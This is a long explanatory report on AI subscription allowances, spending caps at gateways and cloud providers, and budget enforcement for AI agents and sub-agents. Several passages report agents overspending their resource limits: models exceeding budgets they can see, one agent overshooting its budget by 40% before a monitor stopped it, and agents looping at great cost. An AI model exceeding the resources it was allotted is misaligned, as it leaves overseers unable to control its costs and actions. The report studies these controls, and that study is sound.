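Anthropic made a similar exception. Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, says that on 30 October Anthropic renamed its $200 Max 20x plan Ultra and dropped the five-hour limit for verified accounts. Anthropic's help page confirms the exemption for verified accounts, and Soha adds that new accounts keep the limit until Anthropic verifies them. ccclub dates the removal to 1 November, possibly because the rollout happened in stages, as Soha describes.

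The weekly limit remains, at ten times that of the $20 Pro plan. The old session limit was up to 20 times Pro's, according to MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug [Update]* (2026). At those ratios, a Max 20x subscriber who filled every session would have reached the weekly limit in half as many sessions as a Pro subscriber. Without the five-hour limit, an Ultra subscriber can now use the whole week's allowance in one long session.

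### Changing the allowance midway

Companies also change allowances while subscribers are using them. In March 2026, Anthropic reduced the five-hour allowance on free, Pro and Max plans between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time but left the weekly one unchanged. The change became known through an engineer's post on X, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*. From 13 May, Anthropic raised the weekly limit in Claude Code by 50%. It extended the increase first to 19 July and then, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, to 31 August.

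In May 2026, Google tripled the weekly Gemini allowance on paid plans for Antigravity, its programming tool, then tripled it again within days, after complaints that subscribers were running out too quickly. Android Authority's *Google gives Antigravity users another major Gemini quota boost* puts the combined increase at ninefold, but many users said the limits were still lower than before an earlier cut.

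Resets are another way to change an allowance. OpenAI sometimes resets everyone's usage to mark a milestone and lets subscribers save free resets for later. According to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*, a reset can start a new period. If a weekly period due to end on Friday restarts on Tuesday, the next refresh comes the following Tuesday.

An unexpected reset can therefore leave a subscriber worse off for a time. A subscriber might have used 40% of the week's allowance by Tuesday and plan to work through the weekend. Without a reset, they can use the remaining 60% before the allowance renews on Friday and another 100% after that, for a total of 160% by Monday. With a reset on Tuesday, they have only 100% until the following Tuesday. According to *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex (bank rate limit resets)* (VeitB, 2026), complaints from users who planned their usage carefully persuaded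 OpenAI to offer resets that subscribers can save.

Providers have practical reasons to keep limits flexible. Anthropic says it may adjust them to manage capacity and keep access fair. A lower five-hour allowance at busy times pushes some work into quieter hours without reducing what a subscriber can do in a week. Demand for a new model is also hard to predict. Willison reports that Anthropic kept extending subscribers' access to Fable 5 for short periods because it wanted to see how much demand and computing power there would be before committing itself. But subscribers planning a week's work can't be sure how much usage they will have.

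### Bugs that drained the allowance

Anthropic has acknowledged two prompt-caching bugs that used up allowances too quickly. The first came with an update in February 2026. Anthropic fixed it within about a day and reset the limits of all Claude Code users, according to a staff member's post that PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes.

The second problem took longer to find. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning from a conversation once, after an hour of inactivity, but a bug made the program delete it again on every later turn. After each deletion, the conversation no longer matched the stored copy, so the service had to reprocess text it should have reused. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company believes this led to the reports of limits draining faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

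The bug probably doesn't explain every complaint from that spring. MacRumors was already reporting some on 26 March, including one from a Max 20x subscriber whose usage jumped from 21% to 100% after a single prompt. Before the April post, Hallie said the main causes were the peak-hour limits and very long conversations. She said Anthropic had also fixed some bugs, but none had caused incorrect billing.

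In both cases the meter may have been correct. If the service did process the same text again, the extra usage was real, but a fault in Anthropic's software caused it and it counted against the subscriber's allowance. If cached text counted for a tenth as much as new text, a message in a 100,000-token conversation would use the equivalent of about 10,000 tokens with a working cache and 100,000 without one.

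Anthropic reset everyone's limits on 23 April, 13 days after the fix. By then, every weekly window affected by the bug had ended. A subscriber who had just started a new week gained almost nothing from the reset, however much allowance they had lost to the bug.

VeitB writes that the Codex team at OpenAI also used to reset everyone's weekly limits after fixing a major bug, but doesn't say whether any of those bugs affected the meter.

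A fault in the usage display can be mistaken for a fault in the count. Claude subscribers could not see their limits for about ten hours on 7 and 8 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude subscription usage limits not visible in Claude.ai and Claude Code* (2026). An Antigravity user wrote in *Gemini-cli -> Antigravity CLI day 1 impressions* that the display still showed 100% remaining after the allowance had run out, and stayed wrong until the user restarted the program. If the company's servers enforce the limit from their own records, an out-of-date display doesn't let subscribers exceed it, but it does prevent them from slowing down in time.

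### What subscribers can check for themselves

Programming agents such as Claude Code run on the subscriber's own computer, where a log can record how many tokens each request used. The difficulty is converting tokens into allowance. Let *A* be the allowance, let *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on be the numbers of tokens of each type, such as cached input or output from a particular model, and let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be the weights the company gives them. Then

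share of allowance used = (*w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + …) / *A*

The subscriber can read the share from the display and the token numbers from the log. With enough readings from different mixes of work, they can estimate each weight as a fraction of the allowance. They can't determine the weights and the allowance separately, so a 40% cut in the allowance looks the same as a two-thirds increase in every weight.

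Even the fraction is imprecise. If the display rounds to whole percentages and a million tokens move it from 40% to 48%, the true increase is between 7 and 9 points, so the full allowance could be anywhere from 11.1 to 14.3 million tokens of that type. A log on one computer also omits the subscriber's usage on the website and other devices. OpenAI's reset history covers only saved resets from the past 30 days and omits paid and company-wide ones, so subscribers who didn't note those at the time may be unable to work out how much allowance they had in a particular week.

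Comparisons are more reliable because the unknown allowance cancels out. In November 2026, an Antigravity user, mascarenhas, in *[Bug]: agy acp --agent &lt;custom-agent&gt; consumes 4x Gemini quota per token*, compared two consecutive versions of Google's command-line program and found that, with custom agents, version 1.5.17 used four times as much of the Gemini allowance per token as version 1.5.16. This is the user's own measurement, but it doesn't require knowing Google's weights, provided the allowance stayed the same between tests.

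Users can also examine the software. During the complaints about Claude in the spring, a Reddit user took apart Claude Code and reported two bugs that would break caching. The blogger deepakness, in *Claude Code is hitting limits fast*, believes this report prompted Anthropic to investigate. Such an inspection can reveal wasted tokens but not the weights, which are on the company's servers.

TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reports that the weekly allowance on Google's AI Ultra 20x plan fell by 40% on 1 December 2026. The figure comes from one user, who weighted logged tokens by Google's standard developer prices and found a drop from about 2,200 units a week to 1,300. If Google weights subscribers' usage differently, a change in the user's mix of models could account for part of the drop. Google had just withdrawn a cheaper model that many subscribers relied on, and one of the remaining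 models counts about six times as much per step as another. Other users claimed that Google's internal safety checks were counting against their allowances without appearing in the usage display, which a local log couldn't confirm. TechRadar asked Google to explain the changes.

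## Spending caps at AI gateways and cloud providers

Companies whose software calls AI models usually pay for each token, so a program stuck in a loop keeps adding to the bill. Gateways, AI providers and cloud companies let customers set spending caps to prevent this. These caps are easier to understand than a subscriber's allowance because the customer chooses an amount in dollars. But the bill can still exceed the cap, since nobody knows exactly what a request costs until the model finishes it.

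### Checking first and recording afterwards

A customer of Cloudflare's gateway can set up to 20 spending rules. A company might allow each of its agents $20 a day and all of them together $100 a day. Before the gateway forwards a request, it checks every rule that applies, and it refuses the request if any budget has run out. It can therefore refuse a request from an agent that has spent only $5 if the agents together have used up the shared $100.

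The gateway records each request's cost only after the response is complete, so other requests can pass the budget check in the meantime. For example, if the shared cap is $100 and the recorded total is $99.90, 200 requests costing $0.50 each might arrive at the same moment. The recorded total is still below the cap when the gateway checks each request, so it forwards all 200. Once they finish, the total is $199.90, almost twice the cap.

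Cloudflare warns that a burst can "briefly" exceed the limit, meaning until enforcement catches up. The customer still has to pay the extra $99.90.

The overshoot depends on how many requests are in progress at once. If the same 200 requests arrived one per second and each took ten seconds, ten would start before the gateway recorded the first one, and the total would stop at $104.90.

Under a rolling 24-hour cap, the $100 spent in the burst uses up the entire budget, so the gateway rejects all new requests until the burst leaves the window a day later. A fixed daily budget would reset at midnight.

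A gateway also needs a price for every request. If customers pay a provider directly, Cloudflare's limits cover only models whose prices it knows. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that companies run themselves to control their developers' use of Claude. This gateway prices any model it doesn't recognise at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so no model is treated as free. When a user cancels a response and the final token count never arrives, the gateway estimates the cost from the text already sent. Without that estimate, a program could avoid the cap by cancelling every request just before the end.

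### Reducing the overshoot

An atomic counter, which checks and records in one step, prevents this only if the gateway records an amount before it knows the cost. The safe amount to reserve is the most the request could cost. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a request with 10,000 input tokens and up to 8,000 output tokens could cost $0.25. If the model writes only 800 tokens, the request costs $0.07, but the gateway holds $0.25 until the request finishes.

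Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reserves only part of a request's usage in advance. According to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, its gateway for agents estimates the input tokens and deducts them before forwarding a request, then corrects the count when the response arrives. In the example above, it would count the 10,000 input tokens first and could miss up to 8,000 output tokens until then. Because output tokens are more expensive, the missed tokens could account for up to $0.20 of a possible $0.25.

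Another option is to count usage while the model is still writing. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes how the company's API does this for limits on output tokens per minute. A spending cap that worked this way would refuse new requests sooner, although requests that arrived all at once would still get through.

A concurrency limit caps the number of requests in progress. With a limit of ten, the total in the example can't exceed $104.90, however many requests arrive, as long as the gateway records each cost before it lets another request start. But the limit also slows down ordinary traffic. If requests take ten seconds, the gateway can handle only one per second on average, even when little of the budget has been spent.

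The customer can also set the cap below the amount they are willing to spend. With a budget of $100 and 200 simultaneous requests at $0.50 each, the margin would have to be the whole budget. If the gateway also limits the customer to ten requests in progress, a margin of $5 is enough, because the gateway stops accepting requests at $95 and those already running can add at most $5. This assumes that no request costs more than $0.50, but one with a very long conversation can cost much more, so the customer would also need to limit the size of requests.

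### Alerts and hard limits

AI providers use words such as "budget" and "limit" both for controls that refuse requests and for controls that only send a message. OpenAI's current API documentation distinguishes between spend alerts, which notify the customer but let traffic continue, and hard limits, which make requests fail once the month's recorded spending reaches a chosen amount. A hard limit can apply to one project or the whole organisation. OpenAI warns that a hard limit can interrupt a customer's live service, and that spending can slightly exceed the limit before the block takes effect across its systems.

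For a time, OpenAI's monthly budgets only sent alerts. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a customer planned to monitor spending independently and restrict a project's access to models once its spending reached the threshold. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) dates the return of hard limits to 22 July 2026.

Anthropic caps most API customers' monthly spending at between $500 and $200,000, depending on their usage tier. Customers can set a lower cap for the organisation or for a workspace, which is a subdivision of the account. Anthropic refuses requests once a cap is reached. A cap on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of the agents that Anthropic hosts, but the organisation's cap covers all usage.

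A program also has to detect when it has reached a spending cap. When an organisation reaches the cap for its tier, Anthropic returns the same error type as it does for requests sent too quickly. Programs often respond to that error by waiting a moment and retrying, but at the cap every retry fails until the next month or until Anthropic raises the cap. Anthropic adds a separate code to the error so that programs can distinguish the two cases.

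GitLab, which runs a software development platform, relies on less current data. In April, GitLab (2026) introduced a monthly cap for its AI agents that uses periodically synchronised records, so some usage can continue after a customer reaches the cap. In the same announcement, GitLab says a 200-person engineering organisation, for example, can assure its finance department that spending "will never exceed the approved amount". Because usage can continue past the cap, the organisation can promise this only if it sets the cap somewhat below the approved amount.

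The announcement also shows that a cap's effect depends on whose spending it covers. When a GitLab customer reaches the cap for the whole subscription, every user loses access to the agents. A cap on each user stops only the person who reached it, but the customer must add up the individual caps to control the total. In Anthropic's self-hosted gateway, a cap for the whole organisation is a default that applies to each developer separately, so with a cap of $500 a month, 200 developers could spend $100,000 a month.

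### Billing data that arrives hours late

Cloud providers have long offered budget alerts, but these usually depend on billing data, which takes much longer to process than a gateway's own count. AWS says its cost-tracking tool, AWS Budgets, is updated up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that customers may pass a threshold before the alert arrives. At Google, actual costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer.

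According to Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025), customers of this data-storage company can have their budgets updated every hour, but this raises the computing cost of maintaining the budget.

Google avoids the wait by enforcing its new caps on estimated costs. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced caps on several services, including the Gemini API, that trigger within minutes. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the estimates use list prices and ignore discounts. A customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would therefore lose access after spending about $800. Requests already in progress still finish, and the customer pays for them and for any other overshoot. Google advises setting the cap slightly below the true limit.

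A customer can lift a Google cap after it triggers, but the cap then stays off for the rest of the month unless the customer also raises the amount. If a faulty program triggers the cap on the 10th and somebody lifts it without raising the amount or fixing the program, the cap won't stop the spending again that month.

Google's separate caps in AI Studio, its tool for developers, have a lag of about ten minutes, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. The article mentions a developer who reported that charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes even after they had deleted all their API keys, the credentials that let software use the service. Some of that increase may have been earlier usage that was slow to appear on the bill. If the charges did accrue at $10 a minute, the lag would have these effects:

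| Total that the customer relies on | Lag | Spending during the lag |
|---|---|---|
| AI Studio spend cap | about 10 minutes | $100 |
| Snowflake budget with hourly updates | up to 1 hour | $600 |
| AWS Budgets | 8 to 12 hours between updates | $4,800 to $7,200 |
| Google Cloud billing reports | about a day, sometimes longer | $14,400 or more |

Overspending can also build up visibly. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months before capping staff at $1,500 a month in June 2026, according to ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*. If Uber had spent steadily at that rate, three times what it had planned, a monthly budget would have run out after about ten days, so even daily billing data would have revealed the problem in the first month.

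### When stopping costs more than overspending

A spending cap can also stop work that the customer wanted to continue. In 2026, AWS began offering some customers a spending limit for a whole project. When the project reaches the limit, AWS stops all of the project's resources. If the customer then does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. AWS says the limits are designed for experiments, learning and test projects, and are suitable for live services only where a brief pause is acceptable. It also sets a minimum for each limit, based on the project's likely spending, so that normal variation is unlikely to trigger the limit.

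Customers can choose to have AWS act earlier, based on a forecast. AWS then blocks new resources about seven days before the project would reach its limit, pauses idle resources about five days before, and pauses the most expensive active ones about four days before. For some AI models, this last step means deleting the capacity the customer has reserved. If the model is custom, AWS also deletes its weights, and the customer has to train it again. A wrong forecast could therefore destroy a model in a project that would never have reached its limit.

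Whether an automatic stop is worthwhile depends on how likely the spending is to be a mistake. Let *p* be that probability, *D* the further spending before a person could step in, and *S* the cost of stopping legitimate work. Stopping has the lower expected cost when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*S*, which is the same as

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *D*)

Suppose a program is spending $10 a minute and a person can respond within two hours, so *D* is $1,200. If the program runs an online shop that would lose $10,000 from a false stop, an automatic stop makes sense only if the spending is at least 89% likely to be a mistake. For a test project where a false stop costs $100, the threshold is 8%. At night, when a response may take ten hours, *D* rises to $6,000 and the shop's threshold falls to 63%.

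A response between an alert and a complete stop often works better than either. Cloudflare, for example, can keep the service running by switching to a cheaper model, but spending on that model can continue without limit unless the customer gives it its own cap.

Citing unnamed sources, Gurman reports in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* that Apple reduced the daily AI spending cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 and may go as low as $100. Employees who need more can ask senior leadership for an exemption. Some employees said that few of them used the full $300, so the lower cap may save little in ordinary use, but it still reduces the most a runaway program could spend in a day.

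The US media agency PMG has a lower limit of $50 a day, but staff who reach it more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using different models, according to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*. Brainlabs, another agency, uses what it calls checkpoints. When employees reach the top of their spending tier, they show their work to their department head, who can move them to the next tier.

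### When the ledger is unreachable

When a gateway that checks spending before every request can't read the total, it can either let requests through (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed). Anthropic's self-hosted gateway waits up to two seconds for its database, then lets the request through and logs a warning, though customers can choose to fail closed instead. Anthropic explains that failing open prevents a database fault from cutting off access to the models, while failing closed guarantees that no spending goes unmetered. This implies that if the gateway fails open, some spending during an outage may never be recorded.

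The gateway for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for building and running agents, also fails open. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, it lets requests through when the limit service is down or when it can't determine a value the limit depends on, such as the caller's identity. AWS tells customers not to rely on these limits alone for security.

If an accidental outage lasts half an hour, spending at $10 a minute comes to at most $300, and many companies would rather spend that than lose service for half an hour. But heavy usage may itself cause an outage. If a large group of agents suddenly sends thousands of requests, it could slow the database until the checks time out, which would remove the limit just when the customer needs it. Someone could also do this deliberately to get around the limit.

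A compromise is to give the gateway a small emergency budget. If the database stops responding, it could allow another $50 of spending, keeping count itself, then refuse requests until the connection returns. It would have to save those costs and add them to the ledger afterwards. This keeps a short fault from interrupting the service and limits the cost of a long one. If the limit is meant to contain agents that might cause harm, it is safer to refuse all requests as soon as the database stops responding, because the agents could do damage even in a short period without a limit.

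### Limits on time instead of money

A spending cap is a poor measure of how long agents are active. The gateway in AWS's AgentCore comes closer to measuring this because it can limit each user's requests, tokens and open connections. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives a reason for having all three limits. An agent that keeps retrying a failed step makes many requests, a difficult reasoning task uses many tokens, and a long research session may hold a connection open while transferring very little data.

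The limits on requests and tokens cover short periods, so they control speed more than total use. A limit of 50,000 tokens a minute still allows 72 million tokens a day. If an agent calls a model with the identity of the user who started it, that user's limits apply, but if it uses its own identity, the customer has to set separate limits for it.

AWS's *Rate limit metrics* defines the connection limit as the maximum number of requests in progress at any moment, although AWS's announcement describes it as covering how long users hold connections open. A 100-second call occupies one place until it ends, and then another request can take that place. The gateway doesn't add up the time, so a user with a limit of ten can keep ten connections busy all day, every day, using 240 connection-hours a day.

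A limit on action-hours, by contrast, would require a running total. Under a limit of 100 action-hours in any 24 hours, ten agents could work for ten hours and would then have to stop. A connection limit can enforce the same maximum without a record of past use, because *C* connections can't use more than *C* × *W* hours in a period of length *W*. But to stay within 100 hours a day, the customer could allow only four connections, for a maximum of 96 hours. The ten agents could no longer work at the same time, even if they were idle for the rest of the day.

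An open connection is also an imperfect sign that an agent is working. An agent running a long computation on its own machine may have no connection open through the gateway, while another may have several open at once. AgentCore's system for running agents had a separate 60-minute limit on each streaming connection, according to AWS's list of quotas, but that doesn't limit an agent's total time.

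Amazon Quick, AWS's AI assistant for office work, measures use in agent hours, which are closer to the action-hour. AWS defines an agent hour as an hour of use of Quick's AI features, metered by the second. It raised the monthly allotment from 8 to 18 hours for Enterprise subscribers and from 4 to 8 for Professional ones (*Amazon Quick adds always-on agents, a sharper feed, and enterprise controls*, 2026). Enterprise customers pay $3 for each additional hour. A feature that ran continuously for a 30-day month would use 720 agent hours, 702 more than one Enterprise subscriber's allotment, at an extra cost of $2,106.

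Since August 2026, Amazon Quick administrators have been able to cap each user's agent hours. According to AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports per-user resource limits* (2026), Quick blocks new consumption when a user reaches the cap. Unlike AgentCore's connection limit, this cap applies to accumulated time. But agent hours also include chatting and making slides, so they measure people's overall use of Quick's AI features as well as the time autonomous agents spend working.

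## Budgets for AI agents and tests of their enforcement

An AI agent can make hundreds of model calls for one task and pass parts of the task to sub-agents that make more calls. A cap on the whole account may not stop a faulty agent until it has spent money meant for other work, so developers also set budgets for single agents and tasks. Most of these budgets are session totals, which cover one task from start to finish, and usage never expires from them.

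### Reported overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. Khan chose popular agent projects on GitHub that either offered a budget or cost setting or had a fault report with runaway spending in its title. Khan then searched the projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. These were the 63 overspending cases, 28 gaps that the projects' maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and five borderline cases.

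A second rater, who hadn't seen Khan's labels, sorted the reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. The two raters' agreement was 0.837 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on causes, such as retry loops or growing conversations, was only 0.44, partly because one failure can have several causes. Khan therefore treats the causes as exploratory. The 0.837 figure doesn't directly support the count of 63, because Khan reached that count through a separate grouping that the raters didn't score. Under the four labels, 82 of the 110 reports were bugs.

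One user of Claude Code spent $235 in four days because the program got stuck in a loop while condensing a long conversation. The developers fixed the fault within two days of the report. The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, reported by a single user. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, the component that observes an agent's work used up to two million tokens in one call, and a limit on the number of calls would have counted only that one call.

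The catalogue is a convenience sample of public reports in English. It can't show how common overruns are, because Khan selected projects partly for having reports of overspending. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without reference to cost and found possible overruns in 12. Overruns are therefore probably not confined to a few badly built projects, although only one person coded this second sample.

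### Reserving and settling one call

Khan also wrote a budget program that reserves part of the budget before every model call. It estimates the input tokens from the length of the text, adds a safety margin where needed, and assumes the output will be as long as the call allows. If the budget can't cover this estimate, the program refuses the call before it reaches the provider.

Suppose an agent has $1.00 left, and input tokens cost $5 per million and output tokens $25 per million. The agent prepares a prompt that the program estimates at 20,000 tokens, with a maximum answer of 4,000 tokens. The prompt and the answer could each cost $0.10, so the program reserves $0.20 and leaves $0.80 for other calls. The provider then reports 12,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, which cost $0.08. At settlement, the program returns the unused $0.12, so the agent has $0.92 left.

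At every moment, the program maintains

settled costs + outstanding reservations ≤ budget

Total spending can't exceed the budget, however many calls run at once, as long as no call costs more than the amount reserved for it, prices stay the same, and the provider reports usage correctly.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) points out that a program that only adds up completed calls can't prevent a single large call from exceeding the budget, because the call's usage isn't known until it finishes. The program can only block the next call. Reserving budget before each call closes this gap if the provider enforces a maximum answer length.

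Khan compared reservations with five common controls on a task that made an agent retry repeatedly. Three of the controls limited the number of steps, and two tracked the cost but checked it only after each call. With a cap of $0.02, all five exceeded it in 30 of 30 runs, while the reserving program never did. In another test, with a cap of $0.0054, an agent under a step limit spent about $0.075, nearly 14 times the cap, because a step can cost almost any amount.

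A program that refuses every call never exceeds its cap, so a record of no overshoots can be misleading. In the $0.0054 test, the reserving program refused the first call to an Anthropic model, so the agent did no work. A better test used 160 runs in which the models' answers varied. The program never exceeded the cap and never refused a call it should have allowed.

### The cost of reserving too much

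Khan's default method reserves roughly four to six times what calls cost. Across 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.20 times and the median 2.51, so a minority of calls with very large reservations raised the mean. A method that adapts its estimates to past calls lowered the median to 2.11. Direct token counting reduced the reservation to about 1.0 to 1.1 times the actual cost, but added an average of 939 to 1,749 milliseconds per call.

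Large reservations mainly limit how many calls can run at once. Suppose an agent has a $10 budget and every call costs $0.10. With exact reservations, 100 calls can start together. If the program reserves 2.11 times the cost, 47 can start, and at 6.20 times only 16 can. An agent that makes one call at a time loses much less, because each settlement returns the unused money before the next call. Even at 6.20 times, it can make 94 of the 100 calls before it has too little left for another reservation.

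Reserving more money than tasks cost can leave part of a budget unspent. In a trial with Rig, a framework for building agents, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05. The program allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, leaving $0.0096. Tasks cost about $0.0018 each on average, but the program reserved about $0.0104 per task, 5.64 times the actual cost. The remaining money would have paid for five more average tasks but was slightly too little to reserve one.

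Direct counting avoids most of this waste but slows the agent down. It would add 94 to 175 seconds to a hundred calls made in a row, which matters little in an hour-long task but could double the length of a short one.

### Hidden reasoning and wrong usage reports

Some models generate reasoning that the user pays for but doesn't see. According to Khan, this reasoning can take 5 to 50 times as many tokens as the visible answer, and the maximum answer length that the program relies on doesn't limit it. A program that expects at most 1,000 output tokens at $25 per million would reserve $0.025 for them before allowing the call. If the model generates those 1,000 tokens and 20,000 hidden ones, the output costs $0.525, or 21 times the reservation.

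Some providers let customers set a separate limit on reasoning, which the program can add to its reservation. With a reasoning limit of 10,000 tokens, the program would reserve $0.275 for output in this example, but most of that would go unused if the model used only 500 reasoning tokens. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on tasks that use little reasoning. If a provider's output limit already includes reasoning, reserving up to that limit is enough.

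Settlement can also fail, because it relies on the provider's usage figures. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a budget of $0.02 in which the provider reported half of the true usage, and 666 of them went over budget. When the provider reported a fifth of the true usage, all 1,000 went over, by an average of 138%. The program couldn't detect the error, since every settlement returned money that the agent had in fact spent.

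In a further simulation, correcting the ledger against the true bill after every three calls reduced the average overshoot from 138% to 23%, but 593 of 1,000 sessions still went over budget. Few customers could make corrections that often, because cloud billing data usually arrives hours later. They could instead skip the refund and charge every call its full reservation. This removes the reliance on reported usage, but the default method reserves an average of 6.20 times the actual cost, so the budget would buy less than a sixth as much work.

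### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

When an agent starts sub-agents, they can either share one budget or each receive a separate part of it. Khan tested both arrangements with three sub-agents that started at the same time. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the cap was usually 60 thousandths, enough for only two calls.

In the first version, each sub-agent checked a shared counter before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. This creates the same race condition that lets simultaneous requests through a gateway. The table compares this version with four alternatives and gives amounts in thousandths of a cent.

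| Version | Cap | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares with a higher cap, in Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

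A lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check the counter and make a reservation. The locked Python counter is the fairest comparison with the unlocked one, because both had the same cap and the same calls. The other three versions could hardly have exceeded their budgets. One split the budget into separate shares of 20, but each call needed a reservation of 31, so the program refused every call. Another had a cap of 100, which was high enough that even an unlocked counter would have stayed within budget. The third, a locked Rust counter, had a much shorter prompt that used only 1 unit of the budget per call, so three calls could not have come near the cap. Khan also set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, so the 30 runs are closer to one demonstration than to 30 independent tests.

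The locked Python counter was stricter than necessary. It refused the second call because two reservations of 31 exceed 60. If the sub-agent making that call had waited for the first to settle, 37 would have remained, enough for another reservation, and both calls could have run.

The Rust versions with separate shares prevent a programming mistake. In Khan's program, a budget has a single owner, and a parent that passes a share to a sub-agent can no longer spend that share. Code that copies a budget or uses it twice won't compile. An ordinary lock works equally well when the programmer remembers to use it. Neither restrains an agent that can call the model through another program.

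Ye and Tan require that the budgets a parent agent gives to its sub-agents add up to no more than its own. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs, and returning what sub-agents don't use to a common pool. For example, a parent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 and give 30,000 to each of three sub-agents. If one finishes after using 12,000, the pool grows to 28,000, and the parent can give some of that to a sub-agent that needs more.

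A shared pool needs no such transfers, but one sub-agent can take most of it. In another trial with Rig, Khan gave four sub-agents a shared budget of $0.05. Together they spent only $0.04, but one completed 11 tasks and the others completed 4, 6 and 2, because the program served whichever sub-agent made a request first.

Sub-agents can also start sub-agents of their own. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that runs agents and counts each one's usage against its own budget and the budgets of all the agents above it. If a research agent starts a search agent, which starts a summarising agent, a call by the summarising agent counts against all three budgets. An agent therefore can't gain allowance by adding another level. The software also deducts from the parent's budget when somebody starts a copy of an agent from a saved state, so the copy doesn't restore allowance the original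 has already used.

### Results from Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan developed their framework partly in response to a reported case in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. An agent contract describes the task, the tools the agent may use, its resource and time limits, and the conditions for success. Reaching any limit ends the contract. The agent can see its remaining budget, but models sometimes exceed budgets they know about, so a separate monitor checks usage after each action.

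In the largest of four experiments, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. A contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract reduced average usage by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461.

The token limit can't have caused this saving, because the usage that Ye and Tan report under contracts varied too little for any of the 70 runs to have reached 50,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the lower number of rounds, the budget information in the prompts, or both. The number of problems solved also fell, from 42 to 37. This difference was not statistically significant, but a test with 70 problems could easily miss a real decline of that size.

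A second experiment tested delegation on 50 research topics, with three agents working in sequence. Ye and Tan report zero violations, meaning that the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total. An agent can still spend more than its budget, however. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor stopped it, an overshoot of 40%.

Another experiment shows how a time limit can lower a model's success rate. The same model attempted 50 logic puzzles under three settings, ranging from a 30-second limit with no extended reasoning to a 90-second limit with a moderate amount. It solved 70% of the puzzles under the strictest setting and 86% under the loosest, while the share that timed out fell from 26% to 10%. If every timeout counted as a failure, the model solved 35 of the 37 puzzles it finished under the strictest setting and 43 of 45 under the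 loosest. In that case, it was about equally accurate whenever it had time to finish, and the timeouts explain the whole difference in success rate.

In the fourth experiment, agents drafted messages for 24 crisis scenarios. Contracts reduced token use by 23% with no significant change in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

Khan also compared Agent Contracts with the reserving program and a locked Python counter, all under the same $0.02 cap. All three allowed one call, refused the next and stayed within the cap.

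### One limit for a whole run

A run is everything an agent and its sub-agents do for one task. A gateway may treat two requests from the same run as unrelated, especially if they use different keys or go to different providers. Microsoft's TokenOps attaches a run identifier to every call, so calls from the same run count against one budget even when they come from different programs.

An early version had a fault that its tests didn't catch. A research agent and a summarising agent worked on the same run in separate processes, and each process kept its own count of spending. The run had a $2 cap, but each agent could spend $2, for a total of $4. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count to a shared ledger.

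Checking that ledger before every call requires a network request. By default, TokenOps instead checks a local copy and updates the shared ledger just after the call. This can bring back a smaller version of the original fault. If two processes each have a local total of $1.80 and start a call that costs $0.20, the run ends at $2.20. Customers who need a firm limit can choose to check the shared ledger before every call, which is slower.

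When a run has used about 80% of its budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with what it has, so that the run can finish within budget. If the next call could exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the maximum answer length or stops the run. After a stop, it refuses all further calls until a person resumes the run. TokenOps also has rules for detecting signs of a stuck agent, such as repeating the same action with the same result.

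Microsoft tested these rules in 27 runs and compared the results with having no controls. The average cost fell from $0.068 to $0.014 a run, and the number of runs that finished under the cap rose from 18 to 26. Enforcing a cap brings more runs under it, so the second result is weak evidence of the quality of the work. Microsoft notes that a cost limit can't check whether an answer is right.

### Charging for an unknown outcome

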